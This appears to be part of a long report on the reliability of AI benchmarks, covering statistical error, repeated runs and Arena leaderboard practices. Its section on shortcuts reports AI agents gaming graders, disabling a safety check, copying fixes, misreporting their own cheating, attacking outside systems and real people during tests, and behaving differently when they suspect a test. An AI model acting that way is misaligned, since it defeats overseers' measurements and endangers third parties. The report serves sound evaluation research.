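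Beyond that point, scores rose faster than errors fell. Removing the limit cut errors by another 1.6 points but raised the score by almost 4, which put it 6 points above the strictest setting. The extra memory let agents solve items in ways that had been impossible before. One item, for example, requires fitting a statistical model. Some agents begin by installing a large set of data-analysis tools, which uses up the memory under a tight limit before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics themselves and need very little memory. Loosening the limit therefore shifts the advantage from agents that use little memory to agents that can make good use of more.

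SWE-bench items need less memory, and the effect there was smaller. Across 227 items with ten attempts each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about any lead of less than 3 points until the set-ups are known to match. It saw the same pattern in several of its own models but hadn't tested other companies' models rigorously. Its engineers also had the impression that scores varied with the time of day, perhaps because busy servers respond more slowly, but they didn't measure this.

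Terminal-Bench's maintainers applied the method in version 4.0, released in August 2026. They ran the items with far more resources than needed, then chose limits low enough to be practical but high enough not to affect the scores. Every item now has an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely or never reach. They also repaired 19 items and removed eight, two because models refused to attempt them. Most of the remaining errors are refusals and answers that exceed the permitted length.

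The version number now indicates whether old results can be reused. If the first number changes, the items or resources have changed, so evaluators need to run the agents again. If only the second changes, they can regrade the agents' old work. If only the third changes, the old scores remain valid.

Time limits don't always change the result. Dan and colleagues gave each agent 50 minutes per item and graded whatever patch existed at the deadline. Gemini 3.8 Flash ran out of time on 78 items, but its patches for 65 of them passed.

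The amount of reasoning a model does before it answers can matter more. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a Google benchmark of questions that most people can answer, tested models at several levels of reasoning effort. Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered 79.3% correctly at low effort and 91.7% at maximum effort, while Gemini 4 Neon did equally well at both. Developers usually advertise the score at the highest setting, but a customer who wants fast, cheap answers may use the lowest.

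Evaluators also have to decide how to score refusals. Kelly and colleagues counted them as failures because they felt models shouldn't refuse harmless, basic questions. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time, and the Google and OpenAI models never did. A customer would also see a refusal as a failure, but a researcher who wanted to measure only what the model can do might reasonably leave refusals out or report them separately.

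### The margin of error

Even with an identical set-up, a score depends partly on chance, because the benchmark contains only some of the items its creators could have chosen. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the items as a random sample from a much larger pool. A different sample would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error measures how much scores would typically vary from sample to sample.

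The formula takes only a few steps to derive. Suppose a model has probability $p$ of solving an item picked at random from the pool. Its result on that item, $r$, is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Because $r^2 = r$, the variance of one result is

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = E[r^2] - (E[r])^2 = p - p^2 = p(1-p)$$

The score is the average of $n$ such results. If the results are independent, their variances add up to $np(1-p)$. Dividing the total by $n$ to get the average divides the variance by $n^2$, which leaves $p(1-p)/n$. The standard error is the square root of this:

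$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About 95% of the time, the score falls within 1.96 standard errors of what the model would score on the whole pool. For a model that solves 80% of the 500 items in SWE-bench Verified, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/500} = 0.018$, so the 95% interval is about ±3.5 percentage points. For a model that solves 60% of the 89 items in Terminal-Bench 2.0, the standard error is 0.052 and the interval is about ±10 points. Halving the interval takes four times as many items.

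Very small tests provide almost no evidence about small differences. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by 27 points on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The comparison used only 15 tasks, so 27 points is a difference of four tasks. By the formula, a score of 67% on 15 tasks has an interval of roughly ±24 points.

The formula also works badly near 0% and 100%. For Claude Opus 5's 99.4% on 642 items, it gives an interval that reaches almost exactly 100%, as though the model might never fail. Dan and colleagues used a corrected version, the Wilson interval, which here runs from 98.4% to 99.8%.

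All of this assumes a random sample, which benchmark creators rarely draw. SWE-bench's items come from 12 popular projects, so its interval can't show how well a model would do on private company code. The interval also doesn't cover errors in the harness or the grading, so it is the minimum uncertainty a reader should assume. Most of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed don't report an interval.

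### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose model A scores 80% and model B scores 77% on the same 500 items. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2} \approx 0.026$$

If we ignore that both models faced the same items, the 95% interval would run from −2 to +8 points, and B might well be the better model. But most items are easy for both or hard for both, and only the items on which the models disagree help us tell which is better.

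If A alone solves $b$ items and B alone solves $c$, the difference in score is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If A solves 30 items that B misses, and B solves 15 that A misses, the difference is still 3 points, but the standard error falls to 0.013 and the interval runs from about 0.4 to 5.6 points. The same scores that looked inconclusive are now fairly good evidence that A is better. Miller calls this gain in precision "free" because it needs no extra runs. However, it does need each model's result on every item, and developers often publish only the totals.

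A paired comparison doesn't always show which set-up is better. When Dan and colleagues ran GLM-5.3 in two scaffolds, the first solved 15 items that the second missed, and the second solved 21 that the first missed. The first scored 0.9 points lower, but the interval for the difference ran from −2.8 to +0.9, so either scaffold could be better.

Some items are related, and treating them as independent makes a score look more precise than it is. MGSM consists of 250 school arithmetic problems, each in ten languages. A model that can't solve a problem in French will probably fail it in German too, so 2,500 questions provide much less information than 2,500 unrelated ones would. If every group has $m$ items and results within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the score is larger than the simple formula implies by a factor of

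$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Miller measured the effect with Anthropic's models. On MGSM, the simple standard error was 0.86 points, but the correct one, the clustered standard error, was 1.62. That difference is consistent with a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, the clustered error was three times the simple one. On RACE-H, another reading test with only three or four questions per passage, it was 10% larger.

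These methods can also show in advance whether a benchmark is large enough. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\delta$, with a 5% risk of seeing one that isn't there, an evaluator needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,V}{\delta^2}$$

items, where $V$ is the variance of the difference between the two models' results on a single item. For a difference of 3 points, Miller takes $V = 1/9$, gets 969 items, and suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. There is a slip in this example. Its assumptions give $V = 1/12$, which requires only 727 items.

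The example also assumes no luck in the answers themselves. If each model gets one try at each item, luck raises $V$ to $5/12$ under the same assumptions, and the number of items required rises to about 3,600. Comparing models that usually agree takes fewer items, about 780 for Models A and B, which disagreed on only 45 of their 500. Most agent benchmarks have a few hundred items or fewer, so a 3-point lead in a single run will often be too small to detect reliably.

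### Running the same test again

Each attempt at an item also involves luck. If $x_i$ is the model's chance of solving item $i$, then luck contributes a variance of $x_i(1-x_i)$ to each attempt. Averaging $K$ attempts at every item divides the luck by $K$, so the variance of the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{E[x(1-x)]}{K}\right)$$

The term $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ measures how much the items differ in difficulty, and repeating the test doesn't change it. In Miller's example, the chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so $\mathrm{Var}(x) = 1/12$ and the variance from luck averages $1/6$. A second run cuts the total variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. On a benchmark of 500 items, the interval would shrink from ±4.4 points to ±2.5 at best. Narrowing it further would require more items. Repetition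 also can't correct a faulty grader or remove a leaked question.

Setting the temperature to 0 removes luck by making the model always pick the likeliest next token, but Miller advises against it. On a true-or-false question, a model that picks the right answer 60% of the time at the normal temperature would always get it right at temperature 0, and one that picks it 40% of the time would always get it wrong. If the chances of success were spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, this would triple the variance between questions, from $1/12$ to $1/4$, and repeating the questions would not reduce it. Temperature 0 can also change the score itself. If the chances were spread evenly from one-third to 1, the average would rise from 67% to 75% with no change in the model.

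In practice, scores still vary by chance at temperature 0. Bjarnason and colleagues ran three open-weight models in two scaffolds at two temperatures, ten times each on all 500 items of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 attempts in total. For each combination of model, scaffold and temperature, the highest and lowest of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. At temperature 0, one model's scores in the R2E-Gym scaffold still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Computer chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how they divide up the work, and this occasionally changes which token is most probable.

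A single different token can change an agent's result. In a task from Django, two runs of the same model at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. Then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its new code in the wrong place. The other searched the whole directory, read more of the code and fixed the bug.

The standard deviation between runs was typically about 1.5 points. Using this, Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs each agent would need for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement:

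| True improvement | Runs needed per agent |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 36 |
| 2 points | 9 |
| 5 points | 2 |

Many published improvements are only 2 or 3 points and rest on a single run, so some of them are probably luck. But the range across ten runs slightly overstates this risk, because the highest and lowest of ten are further apart than two typical runs. The agents also solved only 16% to 64% of the items on average, and a stronger agent that solves most items every time should vary less. With 36 runs of each agent, an evaluator could establish that one is a point better on the benchmark's 500 items, but it might still be worse on 500 others.

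Luck probably matters more in longer tasks. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office work in real business software, describes three runs of one task by the same model that scored from 0 to 0.679 out of 1, even though the software started each run in exactly the same state. Dan and colleagues analyzed the variation in whether attempts succeeded across nine combinations of model and scaffold. The choice of item explained 32% of the variation, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%, leaving 65% unexplained. Each combination tried each item only once, so the unexplained share includes both luck and the tendency of some models to do better on some items.

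### Getting it right every time

An average score also doesn't show how often a system fails at tasks it can do. Two agents might both score 50%, one by always solving the same half of the items and the other by having an even chance of solving each one. A user could learn which jobs to give the first agent, but would have to check everything the second did.

Two measures separate these cases. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ do. If an evaluator makes $m$ attempts at an item and $c$ of them succeed, the estimates are

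$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

Pass@k and pass^k both equal pass@1 when $k$ is 1. In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of items on a single try. Given five tries, it solved 52.9% at least once (pass@5) but only 15.5% every time (pass^5). If it had had the same 34.4% chance on every item, it would have solved just 0.5% of them all five times. So it solved a core of items reliably and a larger group only some of the time. Pass@k suits a job where someone can easily recognise a good answer and discard the rest. An automated process that runs without checks needs a high pass^k.

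Humanity's First Exam tests this kind of consistency. It has 544 questions in 136 families of four, and the questions in each family require the same skill but differ in their details. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues asked 18 models each question six times, then estimated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four attempts each, for 16 correct answers out of 16.

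The top five models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single try but averaged 85.8% on this stricter measure. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when every answer had to be right. Refusals accounted for 4.4 points of that gap, because a single refusal can make a whole family count as failed.

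The measure is deliberately strict. If a model gets one question right five times out of six, the estimated chance of four correct answers in a row is $\binom{5}{4}/\binom{6}{4} = 1/3$, so one slip removes two-thirds of the family's credit. The leading models still did better than their single-try scores would suggest, because their failures cluster on a few questions. A model with an independent 97% chance on every attempt would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, which is a consistent weakness rather than bad luck. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question and rarely missed the other three.

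A model that sorted the wrong answers by cause attributed 73% of them to misreading an image. Extra reasoning helped little with vision. When Gemini 4 Carbon moved from low to high effort, the share of families it answered perfectly rose from 55% to 98% in mathematics and symbol-handling, but only from 67% to 70% in vision.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier group had got wrong. Because the exam concentrates on known weak spots, its results don't mean that leading models fail one in seven everyday requests. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so the selection is less likely to have been unfair to any one of them.

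The comparison with people is also weaker than the exam's name suggests. Four people tried one question from each family, without calculators or other aids, and the researchers kept only the families whose question at least three of them got right. On those questions, people were right 90.8% of the time, below the leading models' single-try scores. Nobody asked them to answer 16 times, so the exam can't show whether people would be more consistent.

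## Models that take shortcuts during a test

A model taking a multiple-choice exam can recall the answer, work it out or guess. An agent can also use a computer, sometimes for hours, to search files, run programs and, on some benchmarks, access the internet. It may come across the answer, or find a way to meet the grader's criteria without doing the task. Keeping test items out of the training data doesn't prevent these shortcuts.

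The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the US government, divides these shortcuts into two kinds. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, defines solution contamination as gaining access during the test to information that improperly reveals the solution. It defines grader gaming as exploiting a gap in the automated scoring to get a high mark without doing what the task intended.

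CAISI's records contain examples of models looking up answers and of models bypassing checks. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to repair a bug in an open-source library that programmers had long since fixed. It wrote that it would download the fix for "a lesson", and then it read the fix. In another task, a safety check inside a program was failing because some data overlapped, and the bug report suggested removing the duplicates. OpenAI's o4-mini switched off the check instead, and the tests passed.

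CAISI counts an agent's behavior as cheating if it stops the score from measuring what it should, whether or not the agent meant to deceive anyone. This definition is sensible because some of these agents broke no rule. CAISI's instructions for Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, did not forbid models from looking up solutions online. Finding and using an existing fix is good practice for a programmer at work, even though it spoils a test.

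### What CAISI found in its logs

A transcript records everything an agent wrote and did, and CAISI had far too many for people to read them all. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how three reviewer models read each transcript, along with the original score, the intended solution and a list of known tricks for that benchmark. Each reviewer rated its confidence that the agent had cheated from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted a case as cheating if the average was 5 or more. People then checked every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported.

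| Benchmark | Kind of shortcut | Share of logs | Models responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solution contamination | 0.3% | GPT-5 (3 cases), o3 (1) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Solution contamination | 0.1% | o3 (2) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grader gaming | 0.2% | o4-mini (5) |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version | Grader gaming | 4.8% | Several |

These rates are lower bounds, because the human check removed false alarms but could not add cases the reviewer models had missed. They also average over models that behaved differently. Five models each tried 498 SWE-bench items once, and all five cases of grader gaming came from o4-mini. Those cases added 1 percentage point to its score, well within the margin of error for a test of that size.

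The high rate on CVE-Bench, 4.8%, reflects a few badly protected tasks as much as any general tendency to cheat. An agent has to exploit a particular known vulnerability, and the grader checks for an effect on a server, such as whether it has stopped responding. Several models just overwhelmed the server, which requires no knowledge of the vulnerability. There were only 15 tasks, and CAISI found that different models had discovered the same loopholes in some of them.

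A 2026 audit of Cybench transcripts found that 16 of 464 successful runs, or 3.4%, relied on published write-ups of the puzzles, a much higher rate than CAISI's 0.3%. Much of the difference arises because CAISI divided by all its logs, including failures, while the audit divided by successes only. CAISI's four cases at 0.3% imply about 1,300 logs. If agents had solved a third of those, its rate would be about 0.9% of successes. The remaining gap could come from the choice of models, since only two of those CAISI tested ever succeeded this way, or from cases its reviewers missed. It could also be partly chance, because four cases are too few to estimate a rate precisely.

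### Attempts that fail

Agents try to cheat much more often than they succeed. Every model that CAISI tested on Cybench guessed at least once at the secret string that proves a puzzle has been solved, but none guessed correctly. Other agents edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, but the harness restores the test files before grading, so the edits had no effect.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported in July 2026 on models' attempts to cheat in its hacking tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts any action outside the task's scope or against its rules as cheating, whether or not it works. A monitoring model searched the transcripts, and AISI treats the resulting counts as lower bounds. All five models tried to cheat, though nobody had prompted them to. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1%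 (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less, and AISI thinks the details of training matter more than capability.

AISI staff read transcripts by hand before publishing any capability score, and to the best of their knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated a published score. These rates therefore do not mean that a tenth of AISI's results are false. But a score from an evaluator who had not read the transcripts would deserve less trust.

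Asking a model whether it cheated is less reliable than reading what it did. When AISI asked models about their own attempts to cheat, the models said the attempts were wrong less than half the time, and often described forbidden actions as allowed. Their written reasoning was also unreliable. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides for itself when to reason in writing, wrote no reasoning about 87% of its cheating actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of cheating in 40% of cases. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

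One of AISI's tasks was impossible because of a mistake in its set-up. The agent kept trying to get around this, to the point of running code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. This suggests that a faulty task can lead an agent to take shortcuts as well as lower its score, since an agent that keeps trying has no legitimate way to succeed.

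### How much shortcuts can change a score

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, audited ten popular agent benchmarks and found that nine could give near-perfect scores to a system that solved no tasks. Their auditing system was looking for weaknesses, so the result doesn't show how often agents cheat in ordinary runs. They also cite an ordinary run in which the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 copied about a quarter of its correct SWE-bench answers from the projects' histories. Its published score was 81.4%, but it would have scored about 61% without those answers.

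SWE-Bench Pro had the same weakness, in addition to the faulty items that OpenAI later found. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the data company Datacurve reported in May 2026 that Claude had been reading the human fix in the project history, which was available in the test environment. Datacurve had an interest in the finding because it was promoting a rival benchmark, DeepSWE. But the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* confirms that the original set-up gave agents the full history.

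In June, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents. It did so because some models had copied solutions from the project history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. The end of copying may not explain the whole increase, because DeepSWE also has different tasks. Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests, so almost any replacement would have raised its average.

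Even when an evaluator catches every shortcut, it is not obvious how to score them. Suppose an agent makes $n$ attempts, succeeds honestly in $s$ and cheats successfully in $c$. The evaluator can count the cheats as failures, count them as successes or discard them:

$$\frac{s}{n}, \qquad \frac{s+c}{n}, \qquad \frac{s}{n-c}$$

If an agent makes 100 attempts, with 60 honest successes and 10 cheats, it scores 60% when cheats count as failures, 70% when they count as successes, and 67% when they are discarded. As a measure of what the agent could have done honestly, the first score assumes it would have failed all ten tasks, and the second assumes it would have solved them all. Discarding the ten assumes they were no harder than the rest. If agents take shortcuts mainly when a task is too hard for them, 67% is too high.

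The choice made a very large difference when METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in its standard scaffold.

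| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied to judge that the model was not far ahead of others. The cheating therefore made METR more dependent on the developer, although an outside evaluation is meant to provide independent evidence.

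### Models that suspect a test

Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret if the model suspects that it is being tested, because it may behave worse when it doesn't. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was being tested in 96% of runs in one AISI test, the Chinese news site ifeng reported from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A model can consider this without acting on it, but in Anthropic's own audit, awareness of the test seemed to shape one of the model's choices in 43% of transcripts, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which criticises Anthropic for hardly estimating how the model's behaviour changed. Bad behaviour is harder to dismiss, even if the model suspects a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues,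 2026) studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during one of AISI's hacking tests. The model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. Yet in replications it frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it stated that real people would be harmed. The paper therefore advises evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

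### Making shortcuts harder

The simplest protection is to keep the grader and the answers out of the agent's reach. A harness can restore test files, as SWE-bench does, and can also grade in a separate environment. When the grader has to execute an agent's code, Terminal-Bench 4.1 now runs that code in a separate process with limited permissions. For SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI deletes all project history later than the bug report and gives agents no network access. The Center for AI Safety hid the history and blocked GitHub in its version of SWE-Bench Pro, but warns that this may not stop every exploit.

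Cutting off internet access could make an agent look less capable than it is. In CAISI's tests, agents used the internet mostly to install software, and on hacking tasks they also consulted manuals and a public database of factored numbers, as a human expert might. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* therefore sets different limits for different tests. Coding evaluations run entirely offline, while agents in hacking evaluations can install packages and visit approved sites.

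Network limits also protect outsiders. The Decoder reports that OpenAI models tried to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get a benchmark's solution. After the attack by Mythos 5, AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. It resumed most evaluations only after tightening internet access and starting to monitor runs in real time, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

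Clearer instructions are an easy improvement. CAISI's old rules for CVE-Bench forbade agents to look up further details of the vulnerability, which seemed to rule out even downloading the program's source code, a normal step for a human researcher. The new rules allow that download and state that crashing the server by any route other than the vulnerability counts as a failure. They also made the models that review transcripts more accurate, because violations of vague rules are hard to spot.

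The transcripts still need checking, because an agent may find a loophole that nobody thought to close. Since August 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* has included checks for cheating. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, a model reads the full record of every passing attempt and gives zero to any in which the agent cheated. The decision depends on what the agent obtained, so an agent that searches for the solution, finds nothing and then solves the task keeps its mark, although AISI might have counted the search as an attempt to cheat.

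Artificial Analysis also publishes the share of all attempts that passed but then lost their marks. On a pass-or-fail benchmark, adding this share to the corrected score gives the uncorrected score, so readers can see how much the result depends on the reviewer's judgement. Published transcripts allow a stronger check. SWE-bench's public archive let users work out how much the project-history loophole had affected its leaderboard. When an evaluator needs to keep test items secret, CAISI suggests releasing the transcripts for a representative sample of them.

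## What competition does to benchmarks

A developer can raise its score without cheating or improving its model, by testing several versions in private and publishing only the best result. Suppose it has $N$ equally good versions, and chance moves each one's rating with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. On average, the best result will exceed the true rating by

$$\sigma a_N, \qquad a_N=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,N\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{N-1}\,dz$$

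Here $\varphi(z)$ is the bell curve, and $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a result falls below $z$. Any of the $N$ versions can score highest, and the other $N-1$ must all score below it. The value of $a_N$ is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. If the noise is 10 rating points, a developer with 27 versions gains about 20 points from luck alone. The first ten versions account for about 15 of those points.

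### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

The figure of 27 comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a leaderboard that began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the gap between their ratings:

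$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

A 20-point lead means winning about 53% of the votes. That is a small advantage, but many models have ratings closer together than that.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about two million of these contests. The researchers found that Meta had tested 27 private versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release and that Google had tested 10 between January and March 2025. They found none from academic labs. They also entered two identical copies of one of their models, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

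LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. That was right, but a developer can exploit this noise when it is allowed to keep the higher score.

How much a developer can gain this way depends on the number of votes. For two evenly matched models, the formula above implies that a rating based on $n$ votes has a standard error of about $347/\sqrt{n}$ points, ignoring uncertainty about the opponents. The error is about 11 points after 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena requires, and 6 points after 3,000.

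Singh and colleagues report much larger gains, about 100 points for 10 versions in their summary of the private-testing results but about 50 points for 20 versions in a later passage. Both figures come from simulations, and LMArena replied that the result depends on how much variation the researchers chose to put in. To produce these gains, the versions' scores would need standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points, far more than voting noise would cause. Versions that differ that much probably differ in quality too, so part of the gain would be real. LMArena's own estimate is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 that the simple formula gives. Luck from private testing is therefore probably worth 10 or 20 points, enough to pass several close rivals but not to make a poor model look excellent.

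New votes also reduce the effect of luck. If luck added 20 points to the winning version's score over its first 1,200 votes, and Arena pools these with 2,000 votes cast after release, the expected excess falls to about 7.5 points. LMArena is right that the excess tends towards zero as votes accumulate.

More votes don't help if the public can't use the model that received them. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, its Maverick model rose to second place on LMArena's leaderboard. Users were confused because some lower-ranked models seemed better, according to the news article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality". In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters. LMArena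 then published more than 2,000 of the contests and added the public version to the site.

The operators also defend private testing on principle, arguing in a reply quoted by The Decoder that it is a good thing if it helps developers build models that millions of people prefer. This defence is reasonable for a leaderboard that claims only to measure what its visitors like. It is weaker when people treat the ranking as a measure of general ability, because a developer can choose the version that chats most pleasantly over one that is better at other work.

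Testing on Arena also shows developers what voters ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. To test the effect of this data, they raised its share of a fixed training budget from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test drawn from Arena's requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed requests and uses a model as the judge, so the experiment doesn't show how many human votes the model would have gained. But it does show that a model can improve greatly on requests like Arena's without improving much on other tasks.

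Another of LMArena's objections is mostly about definitions. LMArena said that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard, not the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the paper's 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.5%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a developer that launches a model early on the site to confirm in writing that it is identical to the planned public version. Arena removes the rating if the two differ. It labels ratings based on pre-release votes "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. In 2025 LMArena promised to wait for 2,000 new votes when a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, but the current policy gives no number. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, which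 Singh and colleagues had asked for.

Arena has not adopted the most important proposals, which were to publish every private result permanently and to limit each developer to a fixed number of private versions, for example three at a time. Developers can still test as many versions as Arena has room for, see the results privately and withdraw the ones that score poorly.

Both sides of the dispute had something at stake. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, whose models competed on the leaderboard. Arena now sells detailed performance analysis to the companies it ranks. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that this business had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. In October, investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). These sales give Arena a reason to keep large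 developers happy, though they don't prove favouritism.

### Hidden versions on fixed benchmarks

On Arena, different voters judge each version on different requests, so the versions' luck is nearly independent. On a fixed benchmark, versions of the same model answer the same questions and miss many of the same ones, so picking the highest scorer benefits less from luck. Yang and Chen (2026) calculated in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that 27 such versions raise the lead needed for good statistical evidence only as much as 5 to 19 independent versions would, depending on how alike they are.

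Yang and Chen then examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different developers on the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 pairs, the higher-ranked model's lead was too small to be good evidence that it was better, even if its developer had tested only one version. The other three leads passed the ordinary test, but only one still passed after the most cautious correction for 27 hidden versions. Nobody knows how many versions these developers tested, so Yang and Chen don't claim that any of them engaged in hidden selection. Their result suggests that readers of a crowded leaderboard should worry about ordinary noise before hidden selection.

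They recommend that leaderboards ask each developer how many candidates it tested and whether it finalized that list before seeing any scores. A developer could still give a false number. Retesting the chosen model on new questions is safer, because luck on the old ones doesn't carry over.

### Tests that stop telling models apart

Even when developers compete honestly, a fixed test becomes less useful for ranking the leading models as they improve, because more of its items become easy for all of them. GPT-5.2 scored 96.88% on the 2025 AIME mathematics contest and Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 96.68%, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. The contest has 30 questions, so the difference is about 0.06 of a question.

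Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe this loss with a simple model. A benchmark's validity, which in their model means its power to separate the leading systems, is

$$B=\sum_j \omega_j\,\phi(\theta_j-c)\,(1-z_j)$$

Item $j$ has weight $\omega_j$, difficulty $\theta_j$, and exposure $z_j$, which ranges from 0 for a secret item to 1 for one that developers can fully anticipate. The leading models have ability $c$. The function $\phi$ is highest when difficulty matches ability and falls on either side, because items that every model solves or every model fails don't help rank the models. Even an item of ideal difficulty loses half its value when $z_j$ reaches 0.5. Exposure can come from leaked answers or from developers practising on similar items.

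A benchmark can become much worse at distinguishing models when its items are too easy for them. Under a common formula from educational testing, a model of ability $c$ solves an item of difficulty $\theta$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-(c-\theta)})$. Suppose two models differ in ability by 0.5. On items that the weaker model solves half the time, the stronger one solves 62%. On items four units easier, they solve 98.2% and 98.9%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, an evaluator would need about 250 of the harder items or 4,600 of the easier ones, assuming the two models' results on each item are independent.

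Harder questions cost more to write. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost rises faster and faster with difficulty, because few people can write a sound question that the best models can't answer. They also argue that private companies will spend too little on writing such questions. If an improvement is worth $10 in total to the people who use the scores, but a company can collect only $3 of that, the company won't make the improvement if it costs more than $3. Lambert (2026) agrees in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that developers have a much clearer method for raising scores than anyone has for building meaningful tests at the frontier.

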